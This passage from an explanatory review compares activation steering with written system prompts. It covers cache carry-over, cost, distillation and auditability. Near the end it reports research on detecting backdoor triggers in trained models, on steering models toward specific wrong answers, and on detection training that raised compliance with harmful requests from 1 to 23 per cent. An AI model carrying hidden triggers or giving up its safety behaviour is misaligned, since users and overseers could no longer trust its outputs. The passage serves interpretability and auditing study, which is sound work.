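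In another experiment, Belitsky and colleagues made vectors for five styles of reasoning and tested each on 20 questions with a 360-million-parameter model. Replies followed the intended structure 95 per cent of the time for both numbered steps and if-then chains, 90 per cent for analogies, and 35 and 15 per cent for two less common formats. Every reply in the analogy style began with "Just like". This again suggests that the effect persists through the text, because a single edit that produces those two words is enough for the model to continue with a comparison.

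Belitsky and colleagues prefer a single edit because they think repeated edits compound when each carries over into later tokens. The size of this effect depends on how much carries over. As a simplified example, suppose every token receives a direct push of 1 plus a fraction c of the previous token's total push. If c is 0.5, the total rises from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and levels off at 2, twice the intended strength. If c is 0.01, it levels off at about 1.01, and if c is 1, it grows without limit.

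The argument therefore depends on how much of each edit carries over. Belitsky and colleagues didn't measure that directly, because they compared complete methods that differ in which numbers they change, which layers they act on and how long they act. Their cache edits tolerated imprecise settings. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy on school science mostly stayed between 52 and 56 per cent as they varied the strengths. The unguided model scored 53.7 per cent, so some of those settings avoided a large drop in accuracy but didn't improve it.

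### Measuring what stays in the cache

Vitenko measured the carry-over for his vector that discourages a reasoning model from checking its work. He took 789 steered solutions from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.93 million tokens in total, and ran the model over each solution twice. In one run, a hook, the piece of code that adds the vector, acted at the same paragraph breaks as before. In the other, it was off. Since the text was identical, any difference had to come from the edits themselves. For each token he calculated

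ratio = probability with the hook / probability without it

About 1 per cent of tokens came directly after an edited break, and their median ratio was 793. The edits could affect the other tokens only through the cache. The median ratio for those tokens was 1.00, and 99.1 per cent of them had ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, so the cached edits had very little effect on most later tokens.

An earlier test with a similar vector supports the same conclusion. Vitenko steered at every paragraph break and counted paragraphs that opened with a word of doubt, such as "Wait". The vector removed 99 to 100 per cent of them at every stage, from the first paragraphs to the fiftieth, with no sign of its effect fading or the text breaking down. He suggests that the edits didn't build up because paragraph breaks made up only 3 to 5 per cent of the tokens. This fits the case of a small c, but it doesn't refute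 Belitsky and colleagues, whose argument concerns edits at every token.

The replay also reveals little about how old edits affect the start of a paragraph, which is what the vector is meant to change. The hook acted directly on the start of nearly every new paragraph, so the tokens that could show a cache-only effect were mostly in the middle of paragraphs, where the preceding words largely determine what comes next. We therefore can't tell from this test whether old edits would have discouraged a new check if the hook had been off at that point. Even the small changes may matter occasionally. The 0.9 per cent of tokens outside the narrow range amount to about 22 per solution, and one different word can change the rest of a solution.

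The replay is also hard to compare with the success of Prefix Steering. Zhu and Zhu edited the last prompt token, which may receive far more attention than a paragraph break mid-solution, and they then let the model write new text.

Another of Vitenko's experiments comes closer to switching the vector off. While the model solved hard maths problems, the software skipped the vector for blocks of four paragraph breaks, leaving 28 per cent of the breaks unsteered. Vitenko then counted redundant checks, in which the model's answer was already right and stayed the same.

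| Steering | Redundant checks per solution |
|---|---|
| None | 21.1 |
| Skipped in random blocks | 2.9 |
| Skipped where a useful check seemed likely | 7.6 |
| At every eligible break | 1.3 |

Checks came back when the vector was paused, even though the earlier edits were still in the cache and the earlier text in the context. But random pauses brought back fewer checks than the six or so we might expect, which is 28 per cent of the unsteered model's total. Shorter solutions explain part of the shortfall. The rest could be a lasting effect of the steered text, since one expression of doubt often leads to another, but Vitenko didn't test that explanation.

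### Switching guidance off

Suppose a visitor to the health website has received eight short answers and now asks for a full explanation. The operator's software can delete the brevity instruction or remove the steering hook, but neither step fully undoes the guidance's effect on the conversation. Which effects remain depends on whether the software also clears the cache.

| Action | Cached states | Earlier replies |
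|---|---|---|
| Delete the instruction and recompute the cache | No longer include the instruction | Still brief |
| Remove the hook but keep the cache | Still include the edits | Still brief |
| Remove the hook and recompute the cache | No longer include the edits | Still brief |
| Start a new conversation with a new cache | No trace | None |

Deleting an instruction from the start of a conversation changes the text that all the later cached keys and values were based on, so the software has to recompute them. Removing a steering hook doesn't change the text, so software that looks up cache entries by text alone could keep using entries that the model computed under steering. It could even reuse them for another user whose conversation starts with the same system prompt. An operator who steers prompt tokens should keep separate caches for steered and unsteered runs.

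Recomputing the cache still leaves eight brief replies in the context for the model to imitate. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, removing the vector removes its contribution but not that of the examples in the context. As an invented example, suppose the log-odds of a brief answer start at −4, the vector adds 3 and the eight replies add 4. The total with the vector is 3, a probability of 95 per cent. Removing the vector lowers the total to 0, or 50 per cent. In a new conversation without the vector, it would be −4, or 2 per cent. Replies that the model wrote itself might have a larger or smaller effect than the ready-made examples in their tests.

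The ten-turn experiment in *DIAL* suggests that a single guided reply has little lasting influence. The fine-tuned model mostly dropped the concept as soon as the line that activated it was missing, even though the first reply was still in the context. But the next request was on a different subject, and eight guided replies might have a stronger effect than one.

Neither that experiment nor the studies of brief edits guided a model for several turns, switched the guidance off, and compared the next reply with one from a conversation that was never guided. Until someone runs that test, the safest way to remove old guidance is to start a new conversation. If the visitor needs to keep the history, explicitly asking for a long answer will probably work better than deleting the request for a short one.

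### Making the guidance permanent

An operator who never wants to switch the guidance off can train it into the model. Vitenko did this with Qwen3-8B and the vector that discourages checking. The steered model wrote four solutions to each of several thousand maths problems, and he kept the shortest correct one for each. He then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the student, on these solutions and ran it without the hook.

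For comparison, he trained another student on the shortest correct solutions the model produced without steering. He trained two more with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse solutions. The table compares each student with the original model on 1,000 problems of mixed difficulty and 400 hard ones. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Training data | Tokens saved, mixed | Accuracy change, mixed | Tokens saved, hard | Accuracy change, hard |
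|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered solutions | 0.2% | −0.52 | 2.1% | −0.88 |
| Steered solutions | 33.2% | −0.85 | 28.7% | −1.44 |
| DPO, unsteered pairs | 8.5% | −0.12 | 7.7% | −0.25 |
| DPO, steered pairs | 9.7% | −0.40 | 9.7% | −0.50 |

The student trained on steered solutions learned the shorter style, and its paragraphs of doubt fell from 21.5 per solution to 1.7 on the mixed set. Choosing short solutions can't explain this, because the student trained on the shortest unsteered solutions barely changed. But with DPO, steered data added little.

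The style also carried over to other kinds of problem. On school maths, which was not in the training data, the student used 44.7 per cent fewer tokens and lost 0.36 points of accuracy. On competition problems, it used only 15.7 per cent fewer tokens and lost 4.46 points.

Compared with its own unsteered run, the steered model that wrote the solutions lost 0.02 points of accuracy on the mixed set and 0.31 on the hard one. Its student lost more, so some of the student's loss may come from the training rather than the shorter style. Vitenko trained each student only once, so another run could give somewhat different figures.

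With a hook, an operator can leave the vector off for competition problems or reduce its strength, but a trained student has no such setting. Vitenko trained the 8-billion-parameter students with LoRA, which stores the changes in a small set of extra weights, so the operator could still unload those weights to get the original model back. But that removes the whole style at once, and someone has to decide which problems need the style before the model starts to answer.

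## What does each cost in compute, memory and preparation?

Adding a steering vector to a running model takes almost no extra compute or memory. A written instruction takes more, but the difference is noticeable only when the instruction is long, and a server can store it once and share it between requests. For most operators, preparing and testing either method takes more resources than running it, and prompts usually take less work to prepare.

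### Counting operations

Bao and colleagues calculated how much arithmetic each method adds, counting each addition or multiplication as one operation. For each token, a layer performs 24n² operations regardless of context length, where n is the model's width (the number of entries in an activation). The small network that handles each token separately performs 16n² of these operations. The other 8n² compute the queries, keys and values and transform the output of attention. Attending to a context of T tokens takes another 4nT + 3HT operations, where H is the number of attention heads.

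The table gives the totals for a model with L layers, a request of P tokens and an instruction of S tokens. Prompt-only steering edits I tokens of the prompt.

| | Prefill | Each generated token |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no guidance | L(24n²P + 2nP²) | L(24n² + 4nT + 3HT) |
| Added by an instruction | SL(24n² + 2n(2P + S)) | L(4nS + 3HS) |
| Added by full-sequence steering | nP | n |
| Added by prompt-only steering | nI | 0 |

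The steering rows are for steering one layer with a vector already multiplied by its strength. An instruction takes so much more compute because the model has to run every layer on each of the instruction's tokens.

Bao and colleagues applied the formulas to Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, 32 heads and a width of 4,096, with a 100-token instruction. The instruction accounts for 83.57 per cent of the prefill work when the user's request has 20 tokens, and 0.77 per cent when it has 16,000. During decode, with a context of about 150 tokens, the instruction adds 0.41 per cent to the work for each token, and full-sequence steering adds 0.00003 per cent.

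These figures are calculated operation counts, not measured timings. The first percentage is high mainly because a 20-token request takes little computation. Bao and colleagues also calculate that prompt-only steering needs a thirty-seventh of the arithmetic of full-sequence steering, since it edits four tokens instead of 148. An operator would not notice the difference, because even full-sequence steering adds too little overhead to measure.

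In *On representation steering*, Wu warns against claiming that steering saves compute or memory without doing such a calculation, because a prompt's share of both shrinks as contexts get longer. The general point holds, but Wu's summary understates the prompt's overhead. It puts the compute or memory overhead of a 50- to 400-token prompt below 0.06 per cent once the context exceeds 4,000 tokens. In a 4,096-token context, however, 400 tokens fill about 10 per cent of the cache and, by the formulas above, account for 1.4 per cent of the decode work.

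### A long instruction and one vector

Consider a model of 8 billion parameters with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 32 attention heads. Groups of four heads share their keys and values, so the cache holds eight sets of keys and values per layer, each with 128 entries. Every number takes two bytes. For each token, the KV cache needs

2 (key and value) × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 entries × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

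A 1,000-token instruction therefore takes up about 131 MB. A steering vector has 4,096 entries and takes up about 8 KB, or 1/16,000 as much. The next table also gives the arithmetic for a 20-token request.

| | 1,000-token instruction | One steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 131 MB | 8 KB |
| Extra operations before the reply | 13.2 trillion | 82,000 |
| Extra operations per generated token | 527 million | 4,096 |

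By the same formulas, the model needs about 13 billion operations to generate each token without guidance. The instruction adds about 4 per cent to that, and the vector adds practically nothing. The formulas assume a slightly older layer design, so all these figures are approximate. Most of the computation the instruction adds happens in prefill, before the reply starts. The model would have to generate about 25,000 tokens before the extra computation during decoding matched it.

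Few behavioural instructions are that long. "Answer using at most three sentences" is about seven tokens, which take up less than 1 MB of cache. Steering all 32 layers requires 32 vectors, which take up exactly as much memory as two tokens of prompt. The memory and compute used at run time are therefore not a reason for the health website to replace its one-line instruction with steering.

Counting operations also misses part of the delay. To generate each token, the processor has to read all the model's weights from memory, about 16 GB here, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. For a single user, the instruction's cache adds 131 MB, or less than 1 per cent. A busy server reads the weights once for a whole batch of users, but it must read each user's cache separately. With 128 users, the cached copies of the instruction total 16.8 GB, more than the weights. A long instruction can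 therefore slow a busy server by much more than 4 per cent.

### Sharing the stored instruction

Prefix caching lets a server reuse the keys and values of text that several requests start with. The text has to match exactly from the first token, because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it. If a system prompt opens with the visitor's name, the server can't reuse the rest of the prompt for other visitors. Putting the name at the end lets the server reuse everything before it.

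Suppose 100 visitors use the website at once, each with a 20-token question.

| | Memory | Extra operations before the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, stored separately | 13.1 GB | 1,320 trillion |
| Instruction, shared | 131 MB | 14 trillion |
| One steering vector for everyone | 8 KB | 8 million |

For later users, the instruction is already in the cache. The model must still attend to it, which takes about 60 billion operations for a 100-token reply. That is less than half a per cent of the computation the instruction would require for each user without sharing. Depending on the software, the processor may still read the shared copy separately for each user, so sharing can reduce memory traffic less than it reduces storage.

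Companies that sell model access by the token often charge less for cached input, but they delete cache entries after a certain time. The terms differ between companies and change often. Suppose, for example, that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and an entry lasts for five minutes after its last use. Over 1,000 requests in quick succession, a 1,000-token instruction would cost as much as 100,900 ordinary input tokens instead of a million. If requests arrived once an hour, the entry would expire each time and the customer would always pay full price. Most of these customers can't steer the model, so the discount mainly affects how long a prompt they can afford.

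Steering can also interfere with prefix caching, because text steered in different ways needs separate caches. Suppose every request begins with the same 1,000 tokens of medical reference text, and the operator offers ten full-sequence vectors for different styles. The simplest approach is to store ten caches of that text, which take up 1.3 GB in total. Steering only the tokens after the shared text would let all ten styles use the same cache.

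### What reminders add

In *DIAL*'s ten-turn test, repeating an instruction in every turn kept it working better than the steering adapter alone did. This table shows how the repetitions add up for a 100-token instruction in a 20-turn conversation.

| | Given once | Repeated every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tokens in the context at the end | 100 | 2,000 |
| Instruction tokens processed, history cached | 100 | 2,000 |
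| Instruction tokens processed, nothing cached | 2,000 | 21,000 |

After 20 turns, the repeated instruction takes up 262 MB in the 8-billion-parameter model. If the server doesn't cache the history, it has to process one copy at the first turn, two at the second and so on, for a total of 210. The software could keep only the latest reminder, but deleting an old one means recomputing the cache for the question and reply that followed it. A seven-token reminder would avoid most of the problem, since 20 copies total only 140 tokens.

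### Measured delays

Measurements confirm that adding a constant vector takes almost no extra time or memory. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* timed three steering methods on Llama-3.3-70B, for one user at a time. The unsteered model took 60.88 milliseconds per token. Across the unsteered model and the three methods, the slowest and fastest times differed by only 0.67 milliseconds, and one steering method was faster than the unsteered model, so the differences were noise. Steering added 0.3 GB to the 141.7 GB of memory in use.

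Methods that compute a new edit for each instruction or token take more compute. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) introduces FLAS, a method of this kind that moves each activation in three small steps. Before each step, a network about the size of one model layer computes the direction from the current activation and the description of the concept. The table compares FLAS with other methods on Gemma-2-9B, again for one user at a time.

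| Method | Prefill (ms) | Each generated token (ms) | Parameters in the steering network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 57.0 | 57.2 | – |
| Difference-in-means | 59.8 | 57.0 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder direction | 59.6 | 57.5 | – |
| HyperSteer | 182.3 | 57.9 | 9.17 billion |
| FLAS | 93.6 | 79.5 | 255 million |

HyperSteer runs its second network once, before the reply, and then adds a steering vector in the usual way. FLAS starts sooner but takes 21.6 milliseconds longer per token, so HyperSteer catches up by the fifth token. Over 128 tokens, HyperSteer finishes about 2.7 seconds earlier. However, its second network is as large as the model, which adds 18 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter.

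The running time a sparse autoencoder adds depends on how the software uses it. In the table above, the software takes one direction from the autoencoder and adds it as a constant vector. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) instead ran activations through the whole autoencoder at every step in diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly refining a whole passage. This added 5 to 51 per cent to the running time, while a plain vector added at most 3 per cent in the models with published timings.

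Other methods do extra work before the reply begins. The one in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) first ranks the model's layers, which delays every reply. The delay matters most for short replies, where it is a larger share of the total time.

Single-user timings can be a poor guide to speed on a busy server. *DIAL* measured throughput, the number of tokens a server generates per second across all users, for Gemma-2-9B running in the serving program vLLM. The figures are percentages of the unguided model's throughput.

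| Requests at once | 1 | 32 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | 99 | 96 | 98 | 97 |
| FLAS | 85 | 84 | 85 | 86 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 86 | 66 | 47 | 41 |

Classifier-free guidance runs the model twice for each token, with and without the instruction, but reduces throughput by only 14 per cent for a single user. This is probably because the processor spends most of its time reading the weights and can use one reading for both runs. With 256 requests, the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the second run reduces throughput by more than half. DIAL shows no such decline, and its small loss comes mostly from processing the instruction before the reply begins.

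FLAS also adds less delay here than in its own paper. *Beyond Steering Vector* reports a 39 per cent delay per token on this model and predicts 18 to 22 per cent with better-optimised software. In vLLM the delay was 12 to 19 per cent, close to that prediction.

Both timing tables compare steering with an unguided model and leave out ordinary prompting. They therefore don't show whether a written instruction would retain more throughput than DIAL, which retains 97 per cent. A short instruction might well retain more.

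### When building the vector takes as long as reading the text

In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared the time taken by steering and by written guidance. They gave agents a memory of earlier attempts at similar tasks, such as finding objects in a simulated house. One version looked up written guidance and added it to the context. The other looked up stored activations from similar tasks, built a steering vector from the differences between those for good and bad behaviour, and tried several strengths to find the largest that did not change the model's predictions too much.

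| Step | Written memory (ms) | Steering (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Find similar tasks | 13.83 | 13.83 |
| Build the vector | – | 77.42 |
| Choose the strength | – | 130.46 |
| Prefill | 279.89 | 71.09 |
| Total | 293.72 | 292.80 |

Steering saved 208.80 milliseconds of prefill, but building the vector and choosing its strength took 207.88 milliseconds, so the net saving was less than a millisecond. An agent that takes 30 actions in a task could reuse the same vector and strength throughout. But a server with prefix caching could also reuse the prefill for the written guidance, so reuse doesn't clearly favour steering.

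Steering and written step-by-step workflows also performed about equally well. Qwen3-8B's average score on four sets of tasks was 30.6 without memory, 36.3 with steering and 37.9 with workflows. Broader written advice raised it only to 31.8. Combining steering and workflows raised it to 41.9, but would require the resources and preparation for both.

Zhao and colleagues count low storage as another advantage, since the activations from each past attempt take up 45 KB. A 1,000-token instruction takes up even less as plain text, about 4 KB, which is half the size of the 8 KB steering vector in the earlier example. The instruction takes up 131 MB only after the model has processed it into a KV cache.

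### Preparing a prompt or a vector

An operator can write a prompt in minutes and then test it on sample requests. *Beyond Steering Vector* rightly points out that the AxBench prompts involved a hidden preparation step, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt for each concept. That step takes only one call to a cheap model per concept, while FLAS itself learned from example replies that a language model had written for thousands of concepts.

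The table compares the work an operator must do for each new behaviour with the work needed once per model. Times in GPU hours are for Gemma-2-9B on an H200, and training times for single vectors are for the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

| Method | For each new behaviour | Once for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Write and test the text | Nothing |
| Difference-in-means | Collect two sets of examples, record activations, find a strength | Choose a layer |
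| Trained vector | Collect example replies, train for 1.5 to 8 minutes | Find good training settings |
| DIAL | Write the instruction, choose a level | 4.06 hours of training |
| FLAS | Describe the concept | 18.89 hours of training |
| HyperSteer | Describe the concept | 102.39 hours of training |

Difference-in-means needs no more hardware than ordinary use, because recording activations only requires running the model on the examples. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) makes the same point about its own related method, which it prepared on a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B.

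Preparation is usually a greater burden in activation steering than computing time. Someone has to choose examples that isolate the intended behaviour and find a strength that works. AxBench tests 14 strengths on ten requests for each concept, which produces 140 replies for a judge to rate. An operator could test five versions of a prompt on the same requests with 50 replies. A person can also usually see from a bad reply how to reword a prompt, but can't tell from the numbers in a vector how to correct it.

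Training the strength together with the direction requires a longer search for training settings but saves later tests of strength. Bao and colleagues estimate when the saved tests offset the extra search. If the operator tries every combination of four values per setting, the one additional setting raises the number of training runs from 4⁴ to 4⁵, an increase of 768. Each later vector saves 14 tests of strength, so it would take about 55 vectors (768 / 14) to offset the extra runs.

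That estimate assumes that a training run takes as much compute as a test of one strength. If a training run takes three times as much, the method breaks even at about 165 vectors. But few operators would try every combination of settings, so the 768 runs are close to a worst case.

The same reasoning applies to DIAL, whose 4.06 hours of training would be enough to train about 30 separate vectors at 8 minutes each, or 160 at 1.5 minutes each. The comparison is rough because the times are for different models and hardware, and because separate vectors also need example replies, which DIAL doesn't. A general adapter is of no use to an operator who wants only a brevity vector, but an operator whose customers write their own instructions could hardly do without one.

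### Vectors the model already contains

An operator may not need to train or calculate a steering vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, took steering vectors from a model's own neurons, the units in the small network that handles each token. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how strongly it fires. Software can add the same vector at any strength the operator chooses, whether or not the neuron fires.

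Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on which passages activate them and what they contribute to the output. In open-weight models, the resulting vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, without labelled examples or additional training.

For steering, a neuron's output matters more than the inputs that make it fire. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because a single one often fires on unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap's companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), reports that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.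 A neuron's output also keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

Here the operator searches for neurons instead of collecting examples. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, so the operator needs descriptions of them and an automated way to choose among them. Both could be reused for every later behaviour. The operator would still have to find a steering strength and test the replies, which are the slow parts of making an ordinary vector.

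### Many users and changing models

Different users may want different guidance at the same time. With steering, the software keeps a list of vectors and adds the right one to each request. For 256 users of the 8-billion-parameter model, the vectors take up about 2 MB. If each user has a different 1,000-token instruction, prefix caching can't help, and the instructions take up 33.6 GB. That is more than half the memory left on an 80 GB graphics processor after the model's weights take up 16 GB.

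The throughput tests in *DIAL* are encouraging because the server still ran at 97 per cent of its normal speed with 256 requests in a batch, each with its own concept. However, the software must match every vector to the right request as users come and go, whereas serving programs already handle different prompts. Wu counts this sort of integration work as part of the cost of steering.

Prompts are also easier to maintain. When the operator changes to a new model, the old instruction can be reused, though it needs testing again. The old steering vector generally won't work, because the new model may have a different width and will store behaviours along different directions. Even a suitable steering strength doesn't carry over, as Bhandari and Wade's measurements of activation length showed.

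Moving a trained steering method to another model takes even more effort. To use FLAS with Qwen3-4B instead of Gemma-2, its developers had to match several details of the new model's layers and then retrain the steering network. It worked almost as well, scoring 0.960 on new AxBench concepts against 1.015 with Gemma-2-2B. They kept the edit at layer 20 to make the results comparable, but that layer is 56 per cent of the way through Qwen and 77 per cent of the way through Gemma, so an operator would want to test other layers too.

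If the operator has kept the examples and test requests, a program can do much of the rebuilding. An operator with 20 vectors and four model changes a year needs 80 rebuilds, which take less than 11 hours of training at 8 minutes each. But at 140 test replies per rebuild, there are 11,200 replies a year, and someone should read at least some of them.

### Where the costs break even

Steering saves money overall once

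number of requests > extra cost of preparation / saving per request

Suppose a graphics processor costs $2 an hour and performs 200 trillion operations a second during prefill. Processing a 1,000-token instruction takes 0.066 seconds. Without prefix caching, processing it for a million requests takes about 18 hours and costs about $37. If preparing and testing the vector costs $500 more than preparing the prompt, mostly in staff time, the operator breaks even after about 14 million requests. If a new model replaces the current one after 5 million requests, the operator has to pay for much of the preparation again before recovering the first $500.

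The same calculation gives about 2 billion requests for the seven-token brevity instruction. Prefix caching has a similar effect on the long instruction because it removes more than 99 per cent of the arithmetic that steering would have saved. The delay from reading long caches on a busy server would lower that number, but probably not enough to matter to a single website.

Steering makes the most financial sense when an operator runs its own model, serves many users with different long instructions and rarely changes the model. However, the instructions long enough to be expensive are also the hardest to replace. A 1,000-token system prompt usually contains many separate rules, names and exceptions. A constant vector may take up one sixteen-thousandth of the memory, but it conveys only one general tendency.

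The length of the reply can matter more than any of these overheads. The 8-billion-parameter model uses about 13 billion operations to generate each token and about 90 billion to read the brevity instruction. If one method makes the average answer ten tokens shorter than the other does, that saves more compute than leaving out the instruction. In Vitenko's test on school maths, the vector shortened solutions more than the one-line prompt did, so steering used less compute. An operator would have to weigh that saving against steering's lower accuracy on the harder questions.

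## Who can see the guidance, and who can override it?

Suppose a visitor complains that the health website's answer about vaccines left out a warning, and the operator's staff want to know whether the guidance caused the omission. The kind of guidance determines what they and others can find out.

| | Written instruction | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Can read it | Can log it, but can't read its meaning from the numbers |
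| User | Sees it only if the operator publishes it or the model repeats it | Sees only the replies |
| Outside auditor | Can read it in the full logs | Needs the vector and access to the model's activations |
| The model | Processes it as text and can usually quote it | Sometimes reports an edit, mainly after special training |

Operators often hide system prompts, so users may be unable to see either kind of guidance. The difference in visibility matters once someone can access the records.

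A useful log of a steered conversation would include the vector, its strength, the layer, the edited tokens and the examples used to build the vector. The examples are the easiest part to read, but they can mislead. When Xenos and colleagues skewed their examples towards one topic, the vectors pointed mostly at that topic, although each still had the right label.

An auditor who has only the replies can't determine which steering vector was used. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that many different vectors can have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. For example, if the later layers ignore the second entry of an activation, the vectors (3, −1) and (3, 5) produce the same replies. Hidden prompts have a similar problem, since "be brief" and "keep it short" may produce the same reply.

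### Turning a vector into words

Two kinds of tool published in 2026 can help an auditor interpret a vector. One is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), the pair of models Vitenko used. The first model describes activations in words, and the second reconstructs the activations from that description alone, so the description has to contain the information needed to reconstruct them.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start both models as copies of the one they want to study. They first train the pair on summaries of text, then use reinforcement learning to improve the reconstruction. Their measure of success is

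variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The finished NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions contain most of the information.

The descriptions also contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than specific claims. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more often true. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this test is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true.

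A stronger check is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description suggested that it would rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and made a steering vector from the edit, by the same method as Vitenko. When the steering was strong enough, it worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

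Some of these checks can't be used on a constant steering vector, because it has no neighbouring tokens or source passage. An auditor could instead generate several descriptions of the vector and look for shared themes.

The other kind of tool writes examples instead of descriptions. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model called a MAEM to write text that strongly activates a given direction. They reward it according to

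score = the highest cosine similarity between v and the activation of any token in the text

With the toy vector (3, −1), a token with activation (6, −2) scores 1, and one with activation (4, 2) scores 0.71. Anyone with access to the original model can check the score by running the text through it, without needing another model to evaluate it.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested both tools on steering vectors for Qwen3.6-27B. A judge model read eight texts from each method and chose the vector's concept from ten candidates, so guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The AxBench concept vectors came from difference-in-means, and the persona behaviour vectors came from training. The comparison included the J-lens, which lists words the model is poised to output and comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and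 colleagues, 2026).

| What the judge read | AxBench concepts (334) | Persona behaviours (119) |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM examples | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| NLA descriptions | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Summary of J-lens words | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Best matches in 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Replies from the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |

The differences between the MAEM and the NLA are small enough to be due to chance. For persona behaviours, neither did better than reading the steered model's replies. An operator who wants to know what a vector does should therefore read some replies first, then use these tools to look for anything that isn't apparent from the replies.

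A real audit would also be harder than this test. An auditor would have no list of ten candidates, and an unfamiliar vector may combine several features. The MAEM's reward favours the single closest text, and its examples were less varied than those from a search of web text, so it could easily miss a weaker second feature. Running an example through the model can show that it activates the direction, but not why. A cheerful holiday story might activate it because the story is cheerful or because it is about a holiday.

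The MAEM was also better at finding subjects than formats or exact details. In a separate test on sparse autoencoder features, it failed to activate 29 per cent of those for lists and tables, compared with 0.1 per cent of those for topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also gave it directions from models they had trained to respond to a secret trigger. It named the trigger in 69 per cent of samples when the trigger was a theme word such as "violin", but never when it was a three-digit code. An auditor should probably trust it more with vectors for subjects, such as sports, than with vectors for formats, such as bullet points.

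### Training a model to detect an edit

The steered model may also be able to provide information about the steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether a concept vector had been added to their activations and to name the concept. They added each vector at the last prompt token, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Training covered 500 concepts and included unedited runs and random vectors so that the models would not learn to report an edit every time.

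After training, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5 per cent of the edits on 121 new concepts, up from 7.9 per cent before training, and named 71.2 per cent of the concepts. No trained model reported an edit when there was none, but two of the smaller ones detected only 43 and 50 per cent of real edits.

Detection also depended on the edit's strength and direction. Gemma-2-9B detected almost no edits at strengths below 1 but more than 90 per cent at a strength of 2. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa built vectors by other methods, the model detected 64 to 96 per cent of those that pointed roughly the same way as the training vectors, and at most 9 per cent of those that did not. It had evidently learned to recognise directions similar to those used in training, so an operator who built vectors differently could avoid detection unintentionally.

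The training also cut Gemma-2-9B's score on school maths from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent. Applying 90 per cent of the weight change kept detection intact but raised the maths score to only 33.2 per cent.

Detecting an edit did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards specific wrong answers to factual questions. After the detection training, all five gave the wrong answer more often, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Part of this increase is misleading, because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, and an incoherent reply didn't count as the chosen wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55 per cent of the original Qwen2.5-32B's replies were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly.

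The training also weakened safety behaviour in general. Even without steering, Qwen2.5-32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1 to 23 per cent. These results are good evidence that models which detect steering don't automatically resist it. However, the training taught them only to report steering, so the results don't rule out that a model could learn to resist.

### Asking an untrained model

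In late 2025, Jack Lindsey began testing whether a model can report an edit without such training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method, concept injection, in which the experimenter adds a concept's vector to the activations and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. Claude models sometimes named the concept correctly, but according to *Introspection or entropy?*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time even at the best setting.

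A model may answer "yes" correctly only because the edit makes it more likely to answer "yes" to anything. To test for this, *Introspection or entropy?* compares the effect of an injection on the introspection question with its effect on unrelated factual questions. It concludes that current open models do not meet the conditions for introspection. *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* reports no success on that model across a range of layers and strengths. It also cites Lederman and Mahowald (2026), who found that large open models could detect an anomaly without identifying its content.

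In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can tell an internal edit from an unusual input. The models couldn't do so reliably, which suggests they were reacting to something unusual rather than to the edit itself. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's trained detector, by contrast, mostly ignored random vectors and responded to particular directions.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of these experiments and reruns several on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. Models may also deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves, regardless of what the edit did. The most promising candidates for introspection are commercial models that outsiders can't steer, so he puts the burden of proof on researchers inside the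 companies.

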